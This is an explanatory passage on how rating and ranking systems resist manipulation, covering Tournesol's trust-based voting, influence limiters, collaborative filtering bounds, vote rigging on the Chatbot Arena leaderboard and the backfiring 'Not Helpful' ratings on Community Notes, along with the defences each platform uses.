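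They also conjecture that no resilient rule can always recover a majority view, as opposed to a unanimous one. A close vote suggests why. If 501 people hold one opinion and 500 hold the reverse, a rule that always follows the majority must produce the first opinion, but it must produce the reverse if two of the 501 switch sides. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because a rule could make that change smaller by shrinking the gaps between scores as the vote gets closer.

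### One person with many accounts

Lipschitz resilience limits what an account can do. It limits a person only if the platform can stop that person from opening more accounts.

The same gap defeats voting rules meant to limit the influence of wealthy people. Some organisations let holders of a blockchain token vote on decisions, but count only the square root of each holding, so someone with 100 tokens gets 10 votes. If that person spreads the tokens over 100 accounts, they get 100 votes. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) extends this result to a class of rules under which each further token adds less voting power. People can gain votes by splitting their tokens between accounts under any rule that gives small accounts more votes per token than large ones.

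The video recommendation platform Tournesol faces this problem because anyone may join. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that has computed Tournesol's scores since September 2023. When the paper was written, over 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, so each video appeared in about eleven comparisons on average. The software gives each account a trust score, converts trust into votes, and fits a generalised Bradley–Terry model to each person's comparisons. It then puts these models on a common scale, combines them, and converts the result to a displayed score from −100 to 100.

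Trust starts from email addresses. An account gets full trust, a score of 1, if its address belongs to a domain where people can't easily create many addresses. The World Health Organization's domain would qualify, but a public mail service such as Proton wouldn't. The protection therefore depends on the list of domains, because anyone who controls a listed domain can create as many fully trusted accounts as they like.

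Other people need a trusted user to vouch for them. If each vouch passed on the same amount of trust no matter how many a user made, one attacker could vouch for a million fake accounts. But dividing a fixed amount of trust among a user's vouches would mean that each new vouch took trust away from the people they had already vouched for. Tournesol compromises by treating each user as if they had also vouched for five imaginary people. When a user makes $m$ real vouches, each one passes on $0.8/(5+m)$ of that user's trust.

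| Accounts vouched for | Trust passed to each | Total passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.76 |

Trust flows on from those accounts to the ones they vouch for, and an algorithm called LipschiTrust caps every account at 1 in each round of the calculation. Hoang and colleagues prove that if one user's vouches disappear, the total trust of all accounts changes by at most

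$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \times (\text{that user's trust}), \qquad \beta = 0.8.$$

An attacker with full trust, which is 1 unit, can pass on at most 0.8 units to the fake accounts they vouch for. Those accounts can together pass on at most 0.64, the next ones at most 0.512, and so on, and the whole series sums to 4. So one dishonest person can add at most 4 units of trust to their own 1, however many accounts they open. Vouching never reduces anyone's trust, including that of the person who vouches.

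### From trust to votes

If votes equalled trust, most newcomers would have no influence. Tournesol's users asked for newcomers to count, so the platform gives everyone who rates a video at least the same minimum vote, and no account gets more than one vote. It sets the minimum so that the votes given in excess of trust total at most 2 plus 10% of the raters' combined trust.

Suppose 20 fully trusted people and 1,000 fake accounts rate the same video. The fake accounts can have at most 4 votes in total, or 0.004 each, against the trusted people's 20. A plain count would give the fake accounts 1,000 votes. A private rating counts half as much as a public one because outsiders can't audit it. Hoang and colleagues still allow private ratings because someone who recommends a video that criticises their employer may need the protection.

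The final step is a regularised median with $L=0.1$ and two changes. Tournesol aims for the value that only a fifth of the votes fall below, instead of the middle, so that a video scores well only if few people object to it. When Hoang and colleagues varied this fraction on 484 much-compared videos, political videos and videos on divisive topics such as eating meat moved down the most. To settle at that point, the rule has to weaken each upward pull to a quarter of a downward one. (The formula as printed weakens the downward pulls instead, which would favour divisive videos, but the proof that follows it uses the weights described here.)

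The other change accounts for uncertainty. A person who has compared a video only once has an uncertain score for it, so the rule sensibly weakens their pull when the final score is already close to theirs. The pull still never exceeds one unit, so the rule stays resilient. But the pull now grows with distance, so raters can move the score by exaggerating, and the regularised median is no longer strategyproof. Suppose a single rater has a target of 1 and an uncertainty of 1, in a version with $L=1$ and equal pulls in both directions. An honest report gives a score of 0.47, while reporting 3 gives 0.90, which is much closer to their target.

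Tournesol recommends a video only if its displayed score reaches 20. Two full votes at $L=0.1$ can bring an unrated video to 0.2, which the platform displays as 19.6, so Hoang and colleagues conclude that at least three contributors must take part before it recommends a video. Accounts with no trust together hold at most 2 votes, so by the same arithmetic they can never get a video recommended by themselves.

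However, those three contributors could be one person with three accounts. If one of the accounts receives a single vouch, worth 0.133 of trust, the three together hold 2.15 votes, enough for a displayed score of 21. This calculation, like the one by Hoang and colleagues, assumes that every vote pulls upwards with full force. If upward pulls had only a quarter of that force, an attacker would need nine full votes, and a lone attacker with 5 units of trust would fall short.

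### What Tournesol's guarantees leave out

Hoang and colleagues state that they provide no end-to-end security guarantee. They prove limits for separate steps, but an attacker can target several steps at once.

The common scale is an obvious target for manipulation. To save computing time, Tournesol fits everyone else's scale to those of the 100 most active users with a trust of at least 0.1, instead of comparing every user with every other as Mehestan does. A fully trusted user who vouches for three accounts gives each of them a trust of exactly 0.1, so an attacker could try to get several accounts into the 100 by making enough comparisons from each.

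Monotonicity has a similar limitation. Each person's own scores are monotone in their comparisons, but the software then rescales those scores. If someone strengthens their preference for one well-known video over another, the difference between their scores for the two videos grows, and the software may then shrink that person's whole scale. This changes their score for a third video even though they have said nothing new about it.

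For security reasons, Tournesol also avoids predicting what contributors would think of videos they haven't compared, although value models usually do this. A contributor's comparisons affect only that contributor's scores for the videos they compared. A model that generalised across a channel's videos could stay monotone, as the one with non-overlapping categories does, but it would let an attacker move thousands of scores with a few comparisons. Hoang and colleagues list safe generalisation as an open problem.

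A simulation of the whole pipeline had 30 users and 50 videos, and its untrustworthy users wanted the reverse of what most honest users wanted. With a small $L$, the final scores stayed positively correlated with the truth even when honest users were outnumbered. A larger $L$ gave more accurate scores when most users were honest. The simulation assumed that every account with a trusted email address was honest, so it didn't test the case that the vouching bound covers.

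Hoang and colleagues report no manipulation of Tournesol itself. This is weak evidence that the defences work, since nobody may have tried very hard to attack a platform of this size, and a successful attack might go unnoticed. They expected to update the algorithms regularly, so the constants may have changed. Firefox Add-ons lists version 3.8.0 of the browser extension in March 2025 and another release after it, so development did continue.

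### Influence that raters have to earn

A fixed limit treats a rater who has been reliable for ten years the same as a new account. *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) instead lets influence grow with a rater's record. It applies to a recommender system that predicts what a particular user will like, where the system can check raters against that user's later ratings.

Suppose the system gives a 50% chance that Ann will like a film, and Ben's rating would raise this to 80%. His rating would lower the squared error from 0.25 to 0.04 if Ann likes the film, but raise it to 0.64, an increase of 0.39, if she doesn't. The limiter caps the increase in error that a rating could cause at the rater's credit, which is a small starting amount plus the error their past ratings have removed, minus any error they have added.

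With a starting credit of 0.01, Ben can move the prediction only to about 51%. If Ann likes the film, his credit nearly doubles. After six such successes in a row, it exceeds 0.39 and his next rating counts in full.

The designer sets the starting credit according to the size of the attack expected. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, call a system $(n,c)$-robust if an attacker with up to $n$ accounts can do at most $c$ of total damage across all items. A starting credit of $c/n$ per account achieves this, because no account can do more net harm than its starting credit. An attacker may behave well for years to build up credit for an attack, but must first improve the predictions by as much as the attack worsens them. Someone who only wants influence over the predictions does best by rating honestly.

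This protection also makes the system ignore most of what honest newcomers say at first. If the designer wants to withstand ten times as many fake accounts, Ben's starting credit drops to 0.001, and he needs ten successes instead of six. His credit roughly doubles with each success, so the number of successes he needs grows with the logarithm of the number of fake accounts. Resnick and Sami prove that the limiter discards at most on the order of $\log(n/c)$ of information from each honest rater.

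No other algorithm can do much better. *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) proves that every $(n,c)$-robust system must, in the worst case, discard on the order of $\log(n/c)$ of information from each honest rater. The proof uses attackers who guess. A lucky guesser looks like an expert until they have made many ratings, so a system that restrains guessers must also restrain experts. The loss grows without limit as $n$ does, so no useful recommender can withstand an attacker with unlimited accounts. Tournesol therefore can't rely on a well-designed median alone and also needs email domains and vouches.

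*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) shows a similar drawback in a simulated reputation system. Farms of fake accounts raised an attacker's rank when the system averaged its signals about an account. When the system used the lowest signal instead, all three simulated attacks backfired except at small intensities. But this method also ranked honest accounts less accurately than averaging did in every scenario, and the loss of accuracy grew when there was less evidence of merit.

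The influence limiter measures only immediate damage. If Ben's rating misleads the system about how to interpret Carol's, the harm appears in Carol's record. Resnick and Sami consider this a more serious problem for recommenders than for prediction markets, because an attacker can work out how a well-known algorithm will respond. The limiter also gives errors on all items equal weight, so a rater could gain credit on a hundred obscure films and use it on the one that somebody paid them to promote.

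*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol that helps people decide whom to deal with and limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. This guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share the system without first agreeing on who counts as malicious.

### Fake profiles in personal recommendations

Some algorithms limit attackers' influence without keeping a record of them. Collaborative filtering recommends products that similar users liked, so an attacker can create profiles that resemble those of ordinary users and give one product top ratings. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) shows that the damage depends heavily on how the algorithm defines "similar".

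Their main result covers algorithms they call linear. Such an algorithm learns a probability for every possible pattern of ratings, and what it learns from two batches of data together is the average of what it would learn from each, weighted by size. If fake profiles make up a fraction $r$ of the data, the average distortion over a user's first $n$ ratings is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

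Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To prove the bound, let $P$ be the probability that the algorithm would give to a user's whole sequence of ratings if it had learned from honest data alone, and $Q$ the probability it would give if it had learned from the fakes. The real algorithm gives the sequence probability $(1-r)P + rQ$, which is at least $(1-r)P$. The logarithm of the ratio of $P$ to this probability is therefore at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$. That logarithm is a sum with one term for each prediction, so the bound limits the total distortion attackers can cause across everything the user rates, however many items that is.

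With 10% fake profiles, the budget is about 0.105. Yan and Van Roy calculate that a system that would otherwise predict likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time can stay at 75% if it asks new users for 21 ratings before recommending anything. With half the profiles fake, the same formula gives 139 ratings. The budget grows only logarithmically with the number of fake profiles per honest one, so even 99 fakes for every honest profile raise the requirement to about 920.

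The bound holds however the attackers coordinate, even if they know all the honest data, but it is an average over predictions. If the 10% budget were all used on a single prediction, it could shift that prediction by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. A vendor with one product to sell only needs to shift the prediction for that product, and Yan and Van Roy say they guarantee nothing for any one product.

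Nearest-neighbour algorithms, which were common in commercial systems, have no such budget. They find the past users whose ratings agree best with the current user's and use their ratings to predict the current user's. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, attackers copy every honest profile and fill in the missing ratings with wrong ones. The copies agree with the user exactly as well as the originals do, so they remain among the neighbours however many products the user rates. The algorithm predicts 2/3 instead of the correct 1 for every second product, and the error never shrinks.

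They also tested three algorithms on real film ratings from Netflix, with 4,000 honest users in the training data and up to 4,000 fake ones. The fake profiles gave the top rating to half of the 500 films and imitated ordinary ratings for the rest. The nearest-neighbour algorithm's distortion far exceeded the bound, while distortion stayed below it for a linear algorithm and for one that becomes linear as data accumulate. The nearest-neighbour algorithm was also the least accurate of the three on clean data for users with long histories, so this comparison showed no trade-off between accuracy and resistance to manipulation. None of the three was tuned to compete with Netflix's own system, and the attack was a standard one that didn't target any particular algorithm.

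The influence limiter and Yan and Van Roy's bound both rely on the user's own ratings to expose bad predictions. If fake profiles lead the algorithm to predict that Ann will love a film and she doesn't, the algorithm gives those profiles less weight in her next recommendation. A single public score for everybody can't be corrected this way, because the only evidence of what the score should be is the set of votes that an attacker has corrupted.

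## Vote rigging on a Bradley–Terry leaderboard: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by votes that anyone can cast. Its leaderboard is the value model, and the AI models are the options being scored. The leaderboard uses Bradley–Terry scores, which are monotone, so a vote for a model never lowers that model's score. This makes the site a good test of how far monotonicity protects a ranking with open voting from manipulation.

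### From blind votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company that runs it is now called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models that the platform has picked, labelled only A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and then learns the models' names.

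Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to these votes and converts them to the scale of chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that Arena uses only the scale from chess. Elo, the chess rating formula, gives recent games more weight.

Some pairs of models meet much more often than others, so Arena weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This brings the ranking close to a Borda count.

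### Who would want to cheat

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that investors were using Arena scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. A high rank can bring a developer customers, and fans may want their favourite model to win. Arena has money at stake too. It raised \$200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of \$3.1 billion, and it sells developers analyses based on its users' feedback, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

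Gamblers also have a motive to rig votes, because the leaderboard settles some bets. Polymarket Explorer, which tracks the betting site Polymarket, lists one such bet on whether Meta will have the top AI model. A similar one about Anthropic in June 2026 had a trading volume of \$1.81 million.

All these people care about a model's rank, so even scoring by the median would not remove their reason to lie.

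### Seeing through the labels

An attacker first has to work out which models wrote the anonymous answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested how hard this is in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers using only the words in each answer. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers identified most target models with more than 95% accuracy.

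A simulation then added an attacker's votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones. The attacker voted for or against one target model whenever that model seemed to appear, and otherwise didn't vote.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

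The attacker needs so many prompts because, with 129 models and even sampling, each model appears in only about one battle in 65. In Huang and colleagues' results, moving a leading model by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, although they write that it takes fewer than 1,000. The highest figure was for pushing a version of GPT-4o from third to fourth. It already had 77,509 votes, so each new one changed its rating only slightly.

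### How a vote between two models moves a third

An attacker can shift a target model's rank without waiting for it to appear in a battle. Suppose A beat C in 60 of 100 battles, B beat C in 62 of 100, and A and B have never been paired. A's Bradley–Terry score is $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$ above C's and B's is $\ln(62/38) \approx 0.49$ above C's, so B ranks first.

A fan of A now gets four battles between B and C, and votes for C each time although B gave the better answers. B's lead over C falls to $\ln(62/42) \approx 0.39$, which puts A first. These are the scores, shifted so that they add up to zero:

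| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.11 | 0.19 | −0.30 |
| After four votes for C over B | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.26 |

C rises and B falls, as monotonicity requires. But A rises too, because its record against C fixes its lead over C, and C has moved up. If A and B had also met 100 times and won 50 battles each, A would still have overtaken B, because A's score would have stayed at about 0.14 while B's fell from 0.16 to 0.13.

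Monotonicity of individual scores covers only the two models in the battle. Bareilles and colleagues proved a stronger property, fully pairwise monotonicity, which also limits what happens to a third model. When C beats B, A can't gain on C or lose ground to B. This limit doesn't stop the fan, who wants A to overtake B and doesn't mind if C gets closer, from voting for C over B when an honest vote would go to B. Condorcet's judges lied in the same way when they ranked C above B to help A.

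Arena can't simply remove these links between scores, because they make the ranking possible. The 129 models form 8,256 pairs, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows a model onto the leaderboard after as few as 1,000 votes. That is too few to compare it properly with every other model, so its position depends heavily on how its opponents did against each other. Battles with models that Arena has since taken off the leaderboard still affect the other models' scores.

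### Rigging battles the target never enters

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who exploits these links. The attacker tries to identify both models in every battle, then casts the vote that most improves the target's position relative to the model one place above it. The table shows how many places targets that started around 92nd gained on average when the attacker knew every model's name.

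| False-vote strategy | 5,000 battles | 20,000 battles | 50,000 battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only when the target appears | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Uses every battle | 5 | 10 | 22 |

When the platform never showed the target, the first strategy gained nothing, but the second still raised it five places. Another 100,000 votes from ordinary users barely reduced the gains.

Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes are enough to improve a ranking, but a gain of five places from 5,000 battles averages about 1,000 battles per place. These averages come from the middle of the table, so they don't show how many votes an attacker would need to take first place. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half the battles, the gain from 20,000 battles fell from ten places to four.

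A smaller test was closer to real conditions, with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a classifier that had to guess the models' names. Voting in every battle raised the target about five places, compared with about two for an idealised attacker who voted only in battles that included the target. Because there were so few past votes, each false vote had more effect than it would on the real site.

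Their informal proof concludes that every vote changes the target's score, which isn't quite right. In a perfectly balanced set of battles, the effects of the winner's rise and the loser's fall on the target's score would cancel out. The target's rank can still improve, because the loser's score has dropped.

### Careless votes and a test on the live site

Careless votes can change rankings even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of 55,000 published votes on 64 models with random votes to simulate visitors who didn't care. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed put. When the replacement votes all favored the model being followed, each of the three rose, from 21st to 17th, from 39th to 28th and from 36th to 29th. These three models together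 appeared in less than a tenth of the data, so their ranks were easier to change than those of models with more votes.

Bad votes are hard to identify because honest people often disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with unlimited time and the chance to ask for clarification, but agreement among them was still low. A platform that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would lose many careful voters.

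In October 2024 they also tested a voting program on the live site, where it submitted 100 prompts and got past two bot detectors. It voted only for ties to avoid contaminating the results. A tie pulls two models' scores together, but 100 ties among two million votes make no visible difference. About 20% of the answers came from the Yi-Lightning models, which their developer released two days later. The platform was apparently showing new models more often to collect votes on them, which would also make a cheating developer's wait for its own model much shorter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that Arena may make manipulation easier by telling developers when testing begins and what alias their model will have.

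### What the defences can stop

Huang and colleagues consider requiring a login the most effective defence, because an attacker then needs an email address, phone number or social media profile for each account. But a login requirement might also change who votes and how, and a rich attacker could still hire people to vote.

A daily limit helps much more against an attacker who waits for one model to appear than against one who uses every battle. If each account could submit 100 prompts a day, moving a model from second to first place in Huang and colleagues' simulation would take 450 accounts for a day. At the rate Min and colleagues found in the middle of the leaderboard for attackers who use every battle, ten accounts could move a model up one place in a day.

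The platform can also look for unusual voters. Huang and colleagues designed a statistical test that compares each person's votes with those of ordinary users. It catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target is absent, but an attacker who follows the public ranking in those battles can easily avoid it. The platform could publish slightly wrong scores so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Adding more noise catches more attackers but makes the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues found that the test also detected one version of their strategy, but a version that relied only on the published scores was hard to detect.

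Their own proposal is to discard surprising votes. If the scores give one model more than a 70% chance of winning, a vote for the other doesn't count. In their simulation this cut the gain from ten places to six. But the filter also discards honest votes, a serious drawback that the simulation doesn't measure. If the favourite wins 75% of honest votes in some pair, the filter throws out the other 25%. As new votes came in, the favourite's recorded win rate would climb towards 100% and its lead would keep growing. This would make it hard for underdogs to move up, even if their developers had improved them or the early votes had been wrong.

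### How Arena polices its votes

Huang and colleagues told the operators about the problem in August 2024 and worked with them on defences. The site already had bot detection and limits on voting. The operators, then called LMArena, named attacks with fake accounts as a concern in their *Chatbot Arena Policy* and planned an optional login and statistical checks.

Arena has since strengthened its filters. In July 2025 it reported that limits on repeated prompts removed around 10% of votes, and that less than 4% of votes came from conversations in which the visitor tried to get a model to reveal its identity. In September it began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently across all votes, and the ranking barely changed.

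Next to each model's rank, Arena also shows the best and worst ranks the model could have, based on the confidence intervals of all the scores. This range discourages readers from giving much weight to a one-place lead, but it does not correct for false votes. The confidence intervals measure the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes, on the assumption that those votes are genuine.

Since May 2026, the leaderboard has included votes from ordinary single-model chats, 10% of which Arena turns into battles between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, so it added terms to the Bradley–Terry model to correct for both. Such terms can correct for a bias that many voters share, but they can't remove the effect of a fan who votes against one particular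 rival.

A separate leaderboard, Agent Arena, opened in June 2026 and relies less on votes. It ranks models by what happens while they carry out tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt. Users could fake some of these signals, but the published simulations of vote rigging don't apply directly to Agent Arena.

Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the results, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the vote data it used doesn't identify the voters. Outsiders can recompute the ranking from such data but can't tell whether one person cast many of the votes.

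### Has anyone rigged it?

The studies above show that rigging is possible, but their estimates of its effect on rank all come from simulations. In January 2025 the operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Arena later removed anomalous voters, but it described their votes as arbitrary rather than part of a plan, so the removal isn't evidence of an attempt. A careful attacker would be hard to notice, though, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

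The attacks may also be harder or easier today than the simulations suggest. Both main studies appeared before Arena introduced its current weights and its filter for anomalous voters. The weights could help an attacker, because a vote in a rarely seen pair now counts for more. *Leaderboard Hacking*, from November 2026, still concludes that even a leaderboard run in good faith is vulnerable if it uses the Bradley–Terry model. Another formula would change which dishonest votes work, but by Gibbard's theorem no reasonable rule for picking a winner from three or more models can ensure that dishonest votes never work.

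Developers have found ways to raise their scores without false votes. Many test several private versions of a model on the site before release and can then publish the one that scores highest. Arena estimates that picking the luckiest of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to voters. Willison (2025) quotes Chatbot Arena's operators as complaining that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the publicly available version of the model and changed their rules. Filters for suspicious voters would not have helped, since people could honestly prefer the customised model's answers.

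## Community Notes: how a negative rating can raise a score

On Community Notes, a rater who marks a note "Not Helpful" can raise the score that X uses to decide whether to display it, sometimes by more than a "Helpful" rating would have. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, a vote for a model never lowers that model's score. Such reversals may make a value model harder to manipulate, or manipulators may simply learn to predict them.

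### The rating model

A rating is 1 for "Helpful", 0.5 for "Somewhat Helpful" or 0 for "Not Helpful". The algorithm predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ as a sum of four terms:

$$\text{predicted rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- The global average $\mu$ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- The rater's leniency $i_u$ is how much more readily this rater does so.
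- The product $f_u f_n$ multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's. It is positive when the two have the same sign, so it accounts for ratings that people give because a note suits their side.
- The note intercept $i_n$ is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from the ratings alone. It finds the numbers that best predict all the ratings together, with a penalty on large numbers (regularisation). This technique, called matrix factorisation, is still the core of the system, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. X uses a single viewpoint scale, which Selvam and colleagues say typically corresponds to political orientation. But Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the signs are arbitrary, so a negative viewpoint doesn't stand for a particular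 camp. They also note that the penalty keeps new raters' viewpoints near zero, or neutral, until they have rated enough notes.

X displays a note if its intercept exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40. The basic rule in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* also requires the note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Most notes fall well short of the threshold, with a median intercept of 0.24 in Selvam and colleagues' analysis.

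### Reading the score off a line

Once the algorithm has estimated each rater's leniency and viewpoint, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. The line relates each rating, minus the global average and the rater's leniency, to the rater's viewpoint. Its slope is the note's viewpoint, and its height at viewpoint zero is the note intercept. The intercept therefore estimates what a neutral rater would think of the note, even if no neutral rater has seen it.

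Suppose 100 people rate a note "Helpful". Selvam and colleagues set both the global average and the typical rater's leniency at 0.17, so subtracting both leaves 0.66 for a "Helpful" rating and −0.34 for a "Not Helpful" rating. Suppose also that the algorithm minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of $10\,i_n^2 + 2f_n^2$.

If 50 of the raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and the other 50 have 0.5, the best line is flat and the intercept is 0.60, so X would display the note. If all 100 are at −0.5, the points lie on top of each other and lines of any slope can pass through them, so the penalty determines which line the algorithm chooses. A high intercept is penalized more heavily than a steep slope, so the algorithm attributes much of the support to viewpoint, with a slope of −0.70 and an intercept of only 0.28. The note stays hidden, although it has as many "Helpful" ratings as the first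 one.

### When "Not Helpful" helps

Selvam and colleagues found that this calculation can reverse the effect of a rating. This is easiest to see without the penalty and the subtracted terms. In a simple example, several raters at −0.5 rate a note 1, and then another rater, at −1, arrives.

If the newcomer also gives 1, the line is flat and its intercept is 1. If the newcomer gives 0, the line rises from 0 at −1 to 1 at −0.5 and reaches 2 at zero, so the "Not Helpful" rating doubles the intercept. With four raters at −0.5, the intercept is half the sum of their ratings, minus the newcomer's rating, so the newcomer's rating has a negative weight.

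The inference behind this is defensible, as it was for the rude answers in the linear model earlier. If moderates on one side like a note and their more extreme allies don't, the note seems to appeal more to people nearer the centre. The algorithm extends that trend to neutral raters, from whom it has no ratings. The score therefore went up, even though the newcomer thought the note was unhelpful.

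The direction depends on how the raters are spread out. Let $\bar f$ be the average viewpoint of the existing raters, $s^2$ the variance of their viewpoints, and $f$ the newcomer's viewpoint. A "Not Helpful" rating leaves the intercept higher than a "Helpful" one would if

$$s^2 < \bar f\,(f-\bar f) - p$$

where $p$ is a small positive number that comes from the penalty. In Selvam and colleagues' own example, the existing raters average −0.5 and the newcomer is at −1. The right-hand side is then $0.25 - p$, so the rating works backwards if the variance is less than about 0.25, which means a standard deviation below about 0.5. They describe this as the condition for a "Not Helpful" rating to increase the intercept. Strictly, it compares the two possible ratings with each other. Whether the intercept also ends up higher than before depends mainly on whether the rating is lower than the model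 predicted.

The penalty shrinks the effect. The earlier note had 100 supporters at −0.5 and an intercept of 0.28. The table shows its intercept after three more people rate it.

| Viewpoint of the three | All say "Helpful" | All say "Not Helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

A negative rating raises the score only in the first row. The two results in that row differ by 0.12, but without the penalty they would differ by 1. X applies the same penalty to every note regardless of how many ratings it has, so the penalty limits this effect most for notes with few ratings. With the penalty assumed here, a negative rating from a rater at −1 raises the score only if the note has more than eight supporters at −0.5.

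X would not display this note, because it also requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero. That safeguard doesn't remove the effect. If four raters at 0.1, barely on the other side, also rated the note "Helpful", the intercept would be 0.37. One more rater at −1 would then raise it to 0.38 by rating the note "Helpful", but to 0.42, above the threshold, by rating it "Not Helpful".

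These calculations hold the raters' own numbers fixed, but X's algorithm also updates them. Selvam and colleagues say "Not Helpful" is rarely the best way to promote a note, but they don't count how often this happens in the real data.

### Does unpredictability protect the score?

A manipulator who doesn't know about the effect may guess the wrong direction. If a campaign asks its most committed supporters to rate a note "Helpful", the first row of the table shows that they would have helped it more by rating it negatively. A rule that often punished such guesses might discourage people from trying to manipulate scores.

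Voting theory has an extreme version of this defence. Suppose five people vote on a note, and the platform displays it if an odd number vote in favour. Someone who wants the note displayed should vote for it if an even number of the others do, and against it otherwise. Without knowing the other votes, they have no reason to think a false vote would work better than an honest one. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* points out that such parity rules are not strategyproof but give groups no "obvious" manipulation, which is roughly a lie whose best possible outcome is better than the best from honesty, or whose worst is better than the worst from honesty.

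The parity rule also shows the drawbacks of this protection. An honest vote is as likely to hurt the voter's cause as to help it, so the result carries no information about what people think. Anyone who learns the other four votes can also choose the outcome.

A careful manipulator of Community Notes can learn nearly everything they need. X publishes the scoring code and releases the ratings after 48 hours. The condition above depends only on the raters' viewpoints, not their ratings, so even a slightly outdated list of raters is usually enough to determine the direction. Selvam and colleagues derived a formula for the best viewpoint and rating to add. They found that an attacker who missed the ideal viewpoint by up to 0.15 needed at most one extra rating in 99% of cases.

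Even careless manipulators rarely face this problem. A rating can backfire only if the rater is on the same side as the note's average rater and further from zero. Attacking the other side's note is therefore safe, as is rating from a new account, whose viewpoint is near zero. The largest possible value of $\bar f(f-\bar f)$ is $f^2/4$, so even without a penalty, a rating from a viewpoint of −1 can backfire only if the existing raters' viewpoints have a standard deviation below 0.5. For a viewpoint of −0.4, the standard deviation must be below 0.2. In Selvam and colleagues' simulation, fake accounts reached viewpoints only between about −0.4 and 0.4.

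Displayed notes get little of this protection against attempts to remove them. Columbia Journalism Review reported that users on Telegram have tried to return displayed notes to the "Needs More Ratings" category, where the public can't see them. A displayed note usually has supporters on both sides, so the average viewpoint of its raters is near zero, and "Not Helpful" ratings lower its score as the users intend.

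Honest raters with strong views are the most likely to trigger the effect by accident. For example, a rater at −1 might see that a note flattering their own side is wrong and rate it negatively. A bridging system should value that rating highly, because the rater is going against their own side. But if the note's supporters form a tight enough cluster, the rating helps the note appear. The rater could discover this by running a matrix factorisation on the public data, but few people will do that before rating a note.

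So the defect does little to stop manipulators who check the data, and it misuses some of the most valuable honest ratings.

### Bridging without the defect

A negative rating can raise a note's intercept because the model estimates the intercept and the note's viewpoint from the same ratings. Goyal and colleagues show that if the viewpoint stays fixed, the intercept is the sum of what remains of each rating after subtracting the model's other terms, divided by the total of the number of ratings and a penalty constant. Every rating then has the same positive weight. Fitting the viewpoint and intercept together adds a term that links them, and this term can make a rating move the intercept in the opposite direction.

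A platform could therefore estimate a note's viewpoint from something other than its ratings. Selvam and colleagues trained a small neural network that predicts viewpoints from the text of notes with moderate accuracy, because an attacker would need such predictions. X could use a similar network for scoring, which would make the intercept monotone in the note's ratings. But prediction errors would affect the score, and note writers could word a partisan note to look neutral. Neither group tested this. Goyal and colleagues instead propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings tracked quality. That method still fits a note's viewpoint and intercept together, and it reduces to the existing model when all raters have the same weight, so it doesn't guarantee monotonicity either.

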